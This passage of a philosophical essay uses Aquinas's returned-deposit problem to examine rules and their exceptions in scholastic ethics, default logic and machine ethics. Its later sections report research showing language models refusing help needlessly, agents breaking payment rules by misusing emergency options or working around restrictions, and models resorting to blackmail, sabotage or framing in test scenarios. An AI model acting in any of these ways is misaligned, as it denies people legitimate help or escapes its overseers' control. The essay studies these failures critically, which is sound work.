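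In a reply to an objection, he adds that someone applying a remedy may suppose the worst without deciding that it is true, since a remedy that works against a greater evil will also work against a lesser one. So the keeper could lock up the sword as a precaution and still think well of its owner. But if the owner is innocent, the precaution injures him by depriving him of his sword. The reply seems safest for minor precautions, such as waiting until morning.

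Later theologians disagreed about what people owe to someone whose character is in doubt. According to Blank's *Domingo de Soto on Doubts, Presumptions, and Noncomparative Justice* (2015), de Soto, unlike Cajetan, suggested that merely avoiding a false bad opinion of a person may still be unjust. If de Soto is right, a keeper who holds on to the sword while saying he has formed no opinion of its owner may already be wronging the owner.

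Aquinas's rule for doubtful human laws, in *Epieikeia*, gives the keeper less freedom. By this standard, a keeper with a vague suspicion should return the goods or ask someone in authority. Under Aquinas's advice on dangerous deposits, the keeper may move the goods to a safer place, so he could consult a magistrate by taking them to the magistrate's strongroom. This works badly if the magistrate serves the tyrant whom the owner wants to fight.

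Grisez prefers conversation, and says that people who are unsure what they owe can often settle it by asking the other party or through a mediator both trust. An owner who is merely angry might agree to leave his sword with his own brother for a week, and the keeper would then no longer need to prove anything about the owner.

The evidence needed to justify a refusal should probably depend on how long the keeper holds the sword as well as how grave the harm would be. A credible threat is enough to justify keeping it overnight, because he can still return it in the morning but cannot undo a killing. To keep it for a year, he should have evidence that would persuade someone with no interest in the sword. González's demand for good reasons and Grisez's question about doubt both support this standard. Suárez and the revisionists could adopt it too, but Suárez would have to add it to his precept,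 and a revisionist would have to explain why a small chance of a terrible harm doesn't justify keeping the sword permanently.

### What would settle the disputes

The best evidence on whether the duty to return the deposit is outweighed or does not apply would be a text in which Aquinas says whether the refused invader suffers an injury. In Article 8 he calls it an injury to hold goods against their owner's will, but he does not say whether that will counts when the owner wants to attack the town. If he thought the invader suffers a real but justified injury, Ross's picture would fit him; if he thought there was no injury, Suárez and García-Huidobro would be closer to his meaning. Philosophers could settle the same point by finding a case in which a guilty owner has a just complaint against a keeper who acted rightly.

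A text about a deposit stolen during a justified delay would help show what the keeper still owes. The philosophical evidence would come from comparing cases that differ only in whether the owner is innocent. If the keeper owes amends only when the owner is innocent, fairness explains them. If the keeper owes even a guilty owner something for the delay, Ross has the better explanation.

The dispute over evidence depends on whether Aquinas meant his rule for doubtful human laws to cover natural precepts too. He uses the deposit to illustrate equity in human law, which suggests that he might have, but his advice on dangerous deposits asks only whether the harm is apparent and mentions no ruler. The dispute also depends on the philosophical question of whether one night's cautious delay wrongs an innocent owner or only inconveniences him. If it wrongs him, even a short refusal needs strong evidence,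 and the keeper who listened to his neighbour should have handed over the sword.

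## Whether the exceptions can be written into the rule

Aquinas writes in *The Natural Law* that the more particular conditions someone adds to a rule, the more ways it can fail. This applies even to the obvious repair of adding "unless the owner is mad" to "return what you hold in trust". Lawyers and programmers mend rules like this every day, and each mended rule seems more accurate than the last, but by Aquinas's account it also has more ways to fail.

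Aquinas's conditions, such as a guarantee, concern how the keeper returns the goods, while "unless the owner is mad" concerns in which cases he returns them. An example with invented numbers shows why this difference matters.

### Conditions on how to act

Suppose a town requires keepers to return deposits in person, against a signed receipt and within a day. Returning them in person is right in 98 per cent of cases, asking for a receipt in 95 per cent and returning them within a day in 90 per cent. The town's rule is right only when all three requirements are right. If the requirements fail independently, the rule is right in 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 of cases, or about 84 per cent. A keeper who knew only "return the deposit" could avoid these failures, for example by skipping the receipt when the owner cannot write.

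The result changes little if the details don't fail independently. If no two details went wrong in the same case, the rule would be right in 83 per cent of cases, and if their failures overlapped as much as possible, it would be right in 90 per cent. A rule of this kind can never be right more often than its least reliable detail, so Aquinas's remark is true of conditions like these.

### Conditions on when to act

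A condition on when to act removes cases from the rule. If the keeper always knew who meant harm, adding "unless the owner intends harm" could only reduce his mistakes, but he doesn't always know, so it can also cause new ones.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 owners who ask for their goods intend serious harm. A keeper who always returns the goods makes 10 mistakes. A second keeper returns the goods unless he thinks the owner intends harm. He judges people fairly well, spotting 90 per cent of the dangerous owners and wrongly suspecting only 5 per cent of the safe ones. He still misses 1 dangerous owner and refuses about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so he makes about 51 mistakes, five times as many as the first keeper.

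The second keeper does badly because safe owners are so common. Of the 58 or 59 owners he turns away, only 9 are dangerous. He would make fewer mistakes than the first keeper only if he wrongly suspected fewer than about 1 in 110 safe owners.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad, but arming an attacker is usually much worse than making an honest owner wait. If a wrong return counts 100 times as much as a wrong refusal, the keeper who always returns things has a weighted error total of 1,000, and the keeper who uses judgment has a total of about 150. The conditional rule does better whenever a wrong return is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

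The length of the refusal matters too. A night's delay might count as 1, but if keeping an innocent man's sword for a year counts as 20, the keeper's score rises to about 1,090, slightly worse than the score for always returning things. This supports the earlier suggestion that a long refusal needs better evidence.

Further exceptions help less and less. Suppose the keeper adds a clause about a rarer danger, and again spots 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the rest. His false suspicions do as much harm as before, but he has less harm to prevent. With wrong returns still counting 100, the clause does more harm than good if the danger affects fewer than about 1 deposit in 1,800. So people can make a rule worse by adding exceptions, even if every exception is genuine. Aquinas's remark is therefore also partly true of conditions on when to act, although here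 the problem is the keeper's limited knowledge of his depositors.

### Strict rules, listed exceptions and defaults

The second keeper formed an opinion of every owner. Often a keeper knows nothing either way, and then a good deal depends on the form of the rule. Computer scientists met this problem in the 1970s, when they tried to write everyday knowledge in formal logic so that programs could reason with it. The Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), discussed the rule that birds fly, which has exceptions for penguins, ostriches, fledglings and others. He compared three ways of writing it, which carry over to deposits:

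- **Strict rule:** if an owner asks for his deposit, return it.
- **Rule with listed exceptions:** if an owner asks for his deposit, and he is not mad and not an enemy, return it.
- **Default rule:** if an owner asks for his deposit, and nothing known implies that he is mad or an enemy, return it.

The table shows what a keeper can infer from each rule as he learns more.

| What the keeper knows | Strict rule | Listed exceptions | Default rule |
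|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for his sword | return | no conclusion | return |
| The stranger is sane and no enemy | return | return | return |
| The stranger has gone mad | return | no conclusion | no conclusion; the earlier one lapses |
| He has recovered and is no enemy | return | return | return |
| A sane and peaceful owner wants his blankets, and the keeper's house has plague | return | return | return |

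Under the strict rule, the keeper must return the madman's weapon, which is wrong. If he also accepts "never give a weapon to a madman", his rules contradict each other as soon as a madman asks for his weapon back. Reiter points out that the same inconsistency arises if we say that all birds fly and that penguins are birds that don't.

Listing the exceptions removes the contradiction, but the keeper then has to prove that the stranger is neither mad nor an enemy before he can apply the rule. If he relied on this rule alone, he would have no reason to return anything until he had that proof. Similarly, a program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird cannot prove that Tweety is not a penguin, so it cannot conclude that Tweety flies.

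With a default rule, the keeper needs only to have found no exception. In Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, such rules received a logic of their own, which appeared in a journal the following year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) divides a default into a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion:

(the owner asks : he is neither mad nor an enemy) / return the deposit

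A keeper who knows that the prerequisite holds, and has no evidence against the justification, may draw the conclusion. If he later hears that the owner is mad, he must withdraw the conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new premise never forces such a withdrawal, because whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that includes them. Logicians call this property monotony, and call logics without it non-monotonic.

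Default logic offers one exact meaning for "follows" in article 4, where a principle that is always true leads to a conclusion that sometimes fails. "Return deposits" might follow from "act according to reason" as a default, which a reasonable person accepts until he learns something that defeats it. This would fit Aquinas's cautious phrase "a sort of particular conclusion". But whether a default is defeated depends on what the keeper knows, while the failure in correctness that Aquinas describes depends on the facts of the case. If an owner hides his plan to attack the town, the keeper reasons well from the default when he returns the money, but the return is still harmful, and default logic cannot explain why it was wrong.

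People also choose defaults for reasons other than frequency. In a tutorial on default logic, Antoniou observes that a default conclusion need not be the most probable one if a different decision could be disastrous. His example is the presumption of innocence, which courts would keep even if most defendants were guilty. During a civil war, a town could make "keep weapons" the default, with an exception for owners whom the keeper knows to be peaceful. The town would base this default on the harm each kind of mistake could do, as in the example of the 1,000 deposits, rather than on what most owners intend.

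### When defaults conflict

When an invader asks for his money back, the defaults "return deposits" and "do not help attackers" conflict. A standard example of such a conflict in logic is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. A *credulous* reasoner works out each consistent set of conclusions separately, so that someone can choose between them. A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what the sets have in common, and so reaches no view about whether Nixon was a pacifist. This caution is harmless in Nixon's case, but the keeper already has the invader's money, so if he reaches no conclusion, he has in effect refused to return it.

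When two rules conflict, the more specific one sometimes overrides the other. Penguins are a kind of bird, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". This doesn't settle the invader's case, because neither returning deposits nor helping attackers is a kind of the other. Many depositors are not attackers, and people can help attackers without returning a deposit. A programmer could add the more specific rule "do not return deposits to attackers", but would then be listing exceptions one at a time again.

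The philosopher John Horty gives defaults an order of priority instead. Whoever writes the rules can rank "do not help attackers" above "return deposits", and the keeper then refuses to return the deposit. The logic works equally well with the opposite ranking, so someone has to decide first which rule should take priority, which is a moral question.

Conclusions can also depend on one another. Reiter imagines a travel consultant that plans a whole trip on the assumption that the traveller is starting from Palo Alto, then learns that the starting point is Los Angeles. It must undo the first leg, and perhaps the last, but not the hotel in the middle, so it needs a record of which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Likewise, a keeper who hears that the owner has gone mad must stop the carter he hired to deliver the sword, but should still keep it from rusting. Some non-monotonic logics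 block too many conclusions in such cases. Once a penguin is classed as an exceptional bird, it can no longer be inferred that it has wings. In the same way, once the keeper need not return the sword yet, it could no longer be inferred that he must look after it.

### The qualification problem

All three rules fail in the last row of the table, where the keeper knows about the plague but nobody thought to put it on the list. The American computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this kind of difficulty the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule for using a boat harder to apply, and people can still think of more.

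In a section called *Missionaries and Cannibals*, he illustrates the problem with an old puzzle about getting six people across a river in a boat for two. An "inventive dunce" proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When the questioner excludes bridges, the dunce suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the questioner gives the correct solution, the dunce objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. He could raise similar objections to the deposit example by asking whether the owner's brother will steal the sword on the way home, or whether somebody has poisoned the hilt.

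McCarthy's solution is to write a single condition, "unless something prevents it", and to assume that nothing prevents it except what the known facts imply. He calls this assumption circumscription. Let *P* be the set of deposits that the keeper should not return, and let *A(P)* state everything he knows about it, for example that it includes a madman's sword. Circumscribing *P* gives

*A(P)* ∧ ¬∃*Q*[*A(Q)* ∧ *Q* < *P*]

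which means that *P* fits the facts and that no smaller set does. A merchant's money is then outside *P*, because nothing the keeper knows puts it inside, and he returns it. Once he learns that infected goods endanger other people and that such goods belong in *P*, the blankets join the set. He has added facts without rewriting the rule about returning deposits.

McCarthy says that the method's conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. In his example, someone solving a river-crossing puzzle may assume that there is no bridge, but someone standing on a real riverbank should treat this as a conjecture. Similarly, a reader of article 4 can assume that the invader has not changed his mind, but a keeper with the invader at his door may need to check.

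He also denies that probabilities would remove the problem. People settle on the normal interpretation, without sea monsters, before they consider such possibilities or how likely they are. My figures for dangerous owners have this weakness, since a keeper can estimate how many depositors intend harm only after somebody has thought of harmful intentions as a reason to refuse to return a deposit.

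McCarthy's discussion helps Suárez answer the charge that his full precept is empty. McCarthy argues that it is useful to say a tool works unless something prevents it, because this suggests making a plan to use the tool, even though it seems to mean only that the tool works unless it doesn't. Similarly, a keeper who follows "return deposits unless justice forbids it" starts preparing to return the goods and stops only if he finds a reason to. If he followed the reversed precept, "keep deposits unless justice requires their return", he would wrongly start by planning to keep them.

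The qualification problem does not affect Grisez's claim that moral principles can cover every relevant feature of a choice. The conditions on using a boat are all easy to understand once someone mentions them, but hard to list in advance. A human keeper seldom has to list such conditions in advance. If he knows how plague spreads, he can apply a principle about fairness to the blankets when their owner arrives, whereas a programmer has to supply the facts about plague, or some way of learning them, beforehand.

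### Asimov's laws and the Andersons' learned duties

Researchers in machine ethics try to build programs that take moral considerations into account. The best-known rules for such machines come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a study of written rules for robots, reprints his three laws. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must also obey human orders "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law", and protect itself where the other two laws allow.

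Under these laws, a robot keeper could refuse to return the madman's sword, because the first law would override the owner's order. The blankets are a harder case, because returning them may infect the village and keeping them leaves their owner in the cold. If both count as harm, the first law forbids both, and it has no exceptions. The robot would also need a definition of harm, which none of the laws provides.

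In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tried to learn the exceptions from cases instead of writing them by hand. An ethicist describes two possible actions to the program, rates in whole numbers how far each satisfies or violates various duties, and says which action is better. The program starts with a principle so general that it fits any verdict, then raises the principle's thresholds until it fits all of the ethicist's verdicts and none of the opposite ones. If one set of thresholds cannot do this, the program adds another.

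One set of cases concerned when a car should take control from its driver. The ethicist wants the car to take over if the driver is speeding for no good reason, but not if the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital. The program used six such cases to derive a principle with five alternative clauses. One clause lets the car stop a speeding driver only if taking control does not leave people much less protected from imminent harm. Nobody had written this exception for the program, which extracted it from the ethicist's verdicts.

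The method would work for simple deposits. Suppose the duties are to respect ownership and to prevent harm, and the ethicist says to return a sane man's sword but keep a madman's. These two cases are enough to produce a principle that favors the action that prevents more harm or, if neither does, the one that respects ownership. But suppose a merchant then wants his money back to open a shop that will take half of a rival's trade. The program will keep the money if somebody scores the rival's loss as a harm and return it if they score the loss as zero, and it has no way to determine which score is right.

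Anderson and Anderson's program can detect some of these errors. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must have left something out, and the program prompts for another feature or a finer scale. Suárez and Grisez likewise hold that when one return is right and another wrong, the two must differ in some relevant way. The list of features can therefore grow, but only after someone has met a case that requires a new one.

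To test the program, they put 28 dilemmas to five ethicists. The dilemmas concerned driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one ethicist, who worked on the project, agreed with it every time. Without that person's answers, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. An earlier medical program by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, MedEthEx, had needed only four training cases to cover all 18 combinations of three duties.

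These are good results for so few cases, but they test how duties are weighed after a person has picked out the relevant features. Anderson and Anderson expect that agreement would improve if the questions pointed more clearly to those features. They may be right, but someone who asks for the return of a sword will not point out those features to the person keeping it.

### Logics of obligation and purpose

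Other researchers work with *deontic* logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) combines it with defaults. It treats an obligation with exceptions as a result of how facts, obligations and permissions interact, rather than as a basic kind of obligation. This fits the keeper's case, since his duty to return the sword depends on other facts about its owner. However, the work is purely formal and does not explain how a machine would find out those facts.

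Grisez had met the difficulty that a thief and a friend can both lock another man's sword in a chest, but for different purposes. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) addresses this with a logic that applies "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" to an act together with its purpose. For example, a traveller's false promise is impermissible *for the purpose of getting travel money*. A programmer could therefore permit keeping a sword in order to prevent a killing and forbid keeping it in order to own it.

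In this logic, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Taken by itself, this definition implies that because the keeper may not withhold the sword in order to own it, he has an obligation to return it in order to own it, which makes no sense. The system would need a way to exclude purposes that the act cannot serve. It would also need information about the keeper's real purpose, which he may conceal even from himself.

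Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, put Horty's ranked defaults into a simulated delivery robot. It carries a package over a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the river, and people who fall in will drown unless it rescues them. One default requires the robot to rescue anyone in the water, and another forbids it to push anyone off the bridge. The robot starts without these defaults. If it passes a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds the rescue default. It learns the ranking in the same way.

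The robot learned the rules and acted on them in these tests. But the moral judge was itself a program with rules, so the robot learned a morality that a person had already written. Dargasz also says the approach is limited because it neglects consequences and their probabilities. A robot that has ranked rescue above not pushing will apply that ranking whenever both facts are present, however likely it is to reach the drowning person.

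She suggests that such a robot could justifiably push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Finnis would object that some prohibitions should never be open to ranking. A programmer could satisfy him by making "do not push" a strict rule and leaving "return deposits" as a default, but the logic doesn't determine which rules should be strict.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes a more gradual response, in which a machine has less confidence in a rule in novel situations because strict obedience there can have bad results. This seems sensible for the blankets, since few keepers have had plague in the house. It would not help with an invader who comes at the usual hour with his receipt, because the machine would have to detect that his visit was unusual before lowering its confidence.

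### A forbidden square

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a machine has to apply such a rule to what it sees. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine squares. One rule forbids the middle square, but another, which has priority, permits it when there is a green sign. Together they have the same form as "return deposits, unless the owner is mad". The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, which also allows second-best duties. If the cube is in the middle square when it should not be, the robot must move it out, much as a keeper who has wrongly withheld a deposit must make amends.

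The logic itself worked well. The robot moved the cube to the middle square at 53.5 per cent of its opportunities when the sign permitted it, compared with 7.4 per cent when the rules forbade it. Working out what the rules required took about 17 milliseconds per decision. In one experiment the researchers added a rule in the middle of each run, which left the cube in a forbidden position in 152 of 400 runs. In 112 of those runs, the cube had entered that position while it was still permitted. The robot moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

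Most of the failures came from errors in locating the cube. The robot kept the cube out of forbidden squares throughout in only 64.7 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent for a version that received the cube's true position from the simulation. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the ordinary robot's result to 88.7 per cent. The duty to move the cube out of the middle arose 129 times, but in 68 of these the cube was not in the forbidden square, so the robot, like the keeper who refuses 50 honest owners, was often acting on an exception that did not apply.

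Waldner and colleagues also found that "do not enter the middle square" has several reasonable meanings. It may apply to the cube's centre or its whole area, and throughout a movement or only where the cube comes to rest. When they scored the same runs under each reading, the robot obeyed the rule in 97.8 per cent of runs if only the centre counted and only at rest, but in 65.5 per cent if the whole cube counted throughout its path, so the result depended on which reading the engineers chose.

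"Grave harm" is less clearly bounded than a square on a grid. Someone who programs a machine not to return deposits when doing so would cause grave harm has to decide whether a rival's lost trade counts, how likely the harm must be and how far into the future to look. In GenEth, a person makes these decisions by entering numbers for each case. A language model can apply the word "harm" to a description in ordinary English without such numbers, but anyone who relies on the model still needs to know which interpretation of harm it uses.

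## How language models handle rules that fit a case badly

If a programmer writes "return deposits" as a default rule, the program will return plague-infected blankets unless the programmer adds an exception. A language model seldom needs one, because it is a program that has learned to continue text from an enormous quantity of writing, some of it about disease. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and a company that uses it adds instructions in ordinary sentences, such as "release stored goods to the owner on request". The model produces an answer from the instruction and the description of the case together, rather than working through a list of conditions, so it has to judge whether the instruction applies to the case.

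What a language model already knows largely removes the need to list exceptions in advance, but a model may have all the relevant knowledge and still give an answer that ignores it. Like the person keeping the deposit, it may return a madman's sword because the instruction covers swords, or withhold a sane man's because of an exception that does not apply. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly in tests that use shop policies and office procedures.

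### A cent over the limit

For *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a case that breaks it, and varied each case in six steps. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has told the shopper not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In another, a driver waits at a red light on an empty road while somebody on the pavement ahead shivers, stumbles or faints. They gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2024 and 2025, and asked for yes-or-no answers.

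At $10.01, 92.3 per cent of people bought the flour, and 83.3 per cent drove through the light to help someone who had fainted. People's answers also depended on how far a case broke the rule. When a pizza shop delivered only within ten miles, 90.6 per cent refused an order from 15 miles beyond the limit, but 59.6 per cent accepted one from a hundredth of a mile beyond it. The models mostly refused, however small the breach. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and step, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

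Asking for moral reasoning changed little. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it declined to buy the flour at $10.01 because the friend might be upset. When they told it to judge by the virtues, it declined because keeping to the request showed integrity. Asking the smaller GPT-4o mini to reason in steps only narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

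Further training on people's answers worked much better. The table gives the average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes or no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with people's explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

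GPT-4o seems to have learned much more from explanations than from bare answers, even with only 50 explanations per scenario. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's training service rejected most of the data and the two GPT-4o figures come from partly different scenarios. Google's Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. The last row gives the most reason to hope that a model can deal with cases nobody listed. For example, a model that had seen only people's answers about flour moved closer to their answers about red lights and pizza. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also checked whether the trained models had merely learned to say yes more often, and found that the models refused more often when the breach was more serious, roughly as people did.

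A model that agrees with 303 members of the public may still be wrong. Cajetan distinguished two ways a law can fail. At the red light, keeping the rule leaves someone lying on the pavement, so the rule fails "contrarily" and the driver may break it. In another scenario, 79.1 per cent of people gave immediate food stamps to a family whose income was one dollar over the limit. But an income limit has to fall somewhere, and the official handing out the stamps did not set it, so Aquinas would probably have told the official to consult a superior. In the flour scenario, any shopper with a phone could ring the friend, but the experiment allowed only yes or no. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that specialists might follow policy more closely than the public, and that rigid models may be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences.

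Earlier work had asked models to predict people's judgments rather than to decide cases themselves. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) collected 148 cases under three rules. One rule was against jumping a queue. 88 per cent of people would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar go first, but only 5 per cent would let a traveller whose flight left in three hours do so. Another rule was against interfering with other people's property. If a stranger would otherwise kill a man's son, 87 per cent thought it acceptable for the man to paint over a mural by his neighbour's daughter, but only 3 per cent thought it acceptable for him to break all the neighbour's windows for $100.

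The researchers invented the third rule, a summer camp's ban on "cannonballing" into the pool, so that nobody could have learned its exceptions. When the ban was meant to keep water off some artworks, only 32 per cent of people would excuse a small child who jumped in quietly but made a big splash. People apparently asked what the rule was for, as González's keeper asks what property is for. In tests on models that are now long obsolete, leading a model through steps based on such reasoning beat the best existing model by 6.2 points on F1, a score that counts both missed exceptions and false ones.

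### Refusing to help against a bad rule

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training can work like a rule that fits some cases badly. Older tests of needless refusal used harmless questions that sound harmful, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. Current models rarely fail these tests, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for six models. But a model that never refused anything would have the lowest refusal rate, so a low rate is not a good result on its own. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on 141 prompts from biological research, therefore adds 15 requests that every model ought to refuse, and argues that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly.

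These tests leave out requests that do involve breaking a rule, but one that ought to give way. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had a language model write 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In most of them the rule ought to give way, because whoever made it had no authority to do so, because it was unjust, because officials applied it unfairly, or because the user had a compelling reason to break an otherwise valid rule, such as an emergency. The last kind is closest to the deposit example. The remaining requests, included for comparison, came from users who wanted to evade a sound rule without a compelling reason. The researchers collected answers from 18 model versions, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

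The models declined to help in 75.4 per cent of answers where the rule should not have been followed, either by refusing outright or by offering sympathy and other suggestions. They helped in 24.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for the sound rules, so the difference had some effect. They helped least, in 22.7 per cent of answers, where the rule was valid but the user had a good reason for an exception. Some cases called for dangerous knowledge, which might explain a refusal, but the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the other cases.

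In 57.5 per cent of their answers about rules that should give way, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. They also did so in more than half of their refusals. (The true figures are probably lower, because human reviewers found that the language model scoring the answers gave credit for such discussion too readily.) In these refusals, the model resembles a keeper who returns a deposit despite knowing that its owner plans an invasion. Aquinas attributed such failures to passion, but a likelier cause in a model is training that rewarded refusals whenever a request mentioned breaking a rule.

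Simply making a model more willing to help does not solve this. xAI's Grok 4 helped in 58.0 per cent of the deserving cases, the highest rate of any model, but also in 33.5 per cent of the undeserving ones. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive rather than more discriminating. That is slightly harsh, since the gap between its two rates, 24.5 points, is a little larger than the average gap of 20.3, but helping in a third of undeserving cases is still too permissive.

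The cases are also easier to judge than real ones. The researchers kept only those in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once, and they scored each answer as if the user's story were true. In ordinary use the story may be false, so some of a model's caution is more reasonable than it looks in the figures.

### An exception that is not there

The opposite mistake appears most clearly when models work as agents, carrying out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) places agents in seven imaginary organisations with staff lists, internal documents, chat and work tools. In each of its 97 scenarios, a user gives the agent an ordinary job and leaves, and the agent can't finish the job without breaking a rule. For instance, it has to send a batch of payments, but one lacks the second signature that the finance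 procedure requires. The user has no authority to waive the rule, and the people who do are away. The agent ought to do what it can, then stop and report.

The researchers tested 12 models with publicly available weights in 13,968 runs. They varied where the rule appeared and whether the agent was told to keep going until it finished.

| Where the agent met the rule | Broke it, no push to finish | Broke it, told to finish |
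|---|---|---|
| In the user's own instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents rarely broke rules out of ignorance. When agents told to finish the task broke a rule in a document, the rule had already appeared on their screens in 98.3 per cent of cases. In a sample of these runs, 87 of 98 agents had written the rule down before breaking it. The most common reason they gave for breaking it was the user's goal.

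Many of the tools offered an emergency option, and a document explained when staff could use it, for example only during a declared incident. These conditions were never met in the test. The agents most often broke rules by using such an option after the normal route was blocked, which happened in 52 of 178 runs that the researchers examined. One agent noted that an option was for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, and used it anyway. These agents had access to the conditions but acted as though a blocked task were an emergency, whereas the programs in the previous section acted on false exceptions because they misread the facts, as when a robot mistook a cube's position.

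When instructed to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 per cent of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 per cent, so such behaviour is not inevitable in language models. The study leaves out the strongest commercial models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for a similar failure, in which agents understand a constraint but break it to improve a performance figure without being told to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its model Claude sometimes took actions nobody intended, including working around restrictions, with minimal effect on the outside world.

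The position of the rule may explain why models are too strict about flour and too lax about payments. In the flour scenario, the limit is part of the request, and the models almost never departed from it. In the payment scenario, the request is to finish the job, and the limit is in a document written by someone else. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions too closely, at the expense of rules they find elsewhere. If so, the same habit can produce either mistake, and making a model generally stricter or more flexible would fix one mistake but worsen the other. However, the two studies used different models, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same ones.

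### Training on rules and training on reasons

Developers can try to prevent these mistakes by giving a model more rules or by teaching it what the rules are for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mainly takes the second approach. It describes the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and says Claude should use judgment like an experienced professional rather than work through a checklist. It also contains a few "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document directly in training, to produce examples and to rank answers.

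The arrangement looks like Koons's reading of Aquinas, in which most rules have exceptions that take judgment to find and a few prohibitions have none. The reasons for the prohibitions differ, however. Finnis thinks nobody could ever have a good reason to break a moral absolute. Askell and colleagues allow that keeping a hard constraint might be a mistake in some rare case, but think reliability is worth that risk. In Aquinas's terms, they tell the model to treat a precept that may hold only for the most part as though it always held.

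In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how including reasons in training examples affects a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fictional situations in which it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22 per cent of trials. Training it on roughly 10,000 examples of a model refusing to do such things in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

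Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of a different kind of example worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. In these, a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round some oversight, and the model gave advice. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on test-like examples alone did not improve results on audits that the training had not covered. The quality of the reasoning evidently mattered, because misconduct rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the last step, in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

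González and Grisez would expect a result like this, since both think that someone who knows why a precept holds can apply it to cases nobody has described. But every temptation in the experiment was something the model should refuse, so the result shows only that reasons help a model keep a prohibition in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't show that they help a model see when a rule should yield, which the keeper also needs to do. The training on people's explanations is better evidence about exceptions, and there GPT-4o benefited clearly and Gemini less so.

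The researchers produced the most effective examples with reasons by telling a model to be open about its doubts and stay within established rules. If the model thought a rule unjust, it was to argue for changing the rule but leave the decision to humans. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this deference rather than from the reasons. These instructions are close to Aquinas's rule for doubtful human laws. They would suit the agent with the unsigned payment very well, but they would not have helped a keeper alone in his house decide what to do about the plague.

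### Whether a model can have prudence

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that draws on Aquinas's account of the intellect, denies that machines have the kind of judgment the keeper of the deposit needs. It says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" and that only a human being is truly a moral agent, who can follow conscience and discern "with prudence" the good that is possible in each situation.

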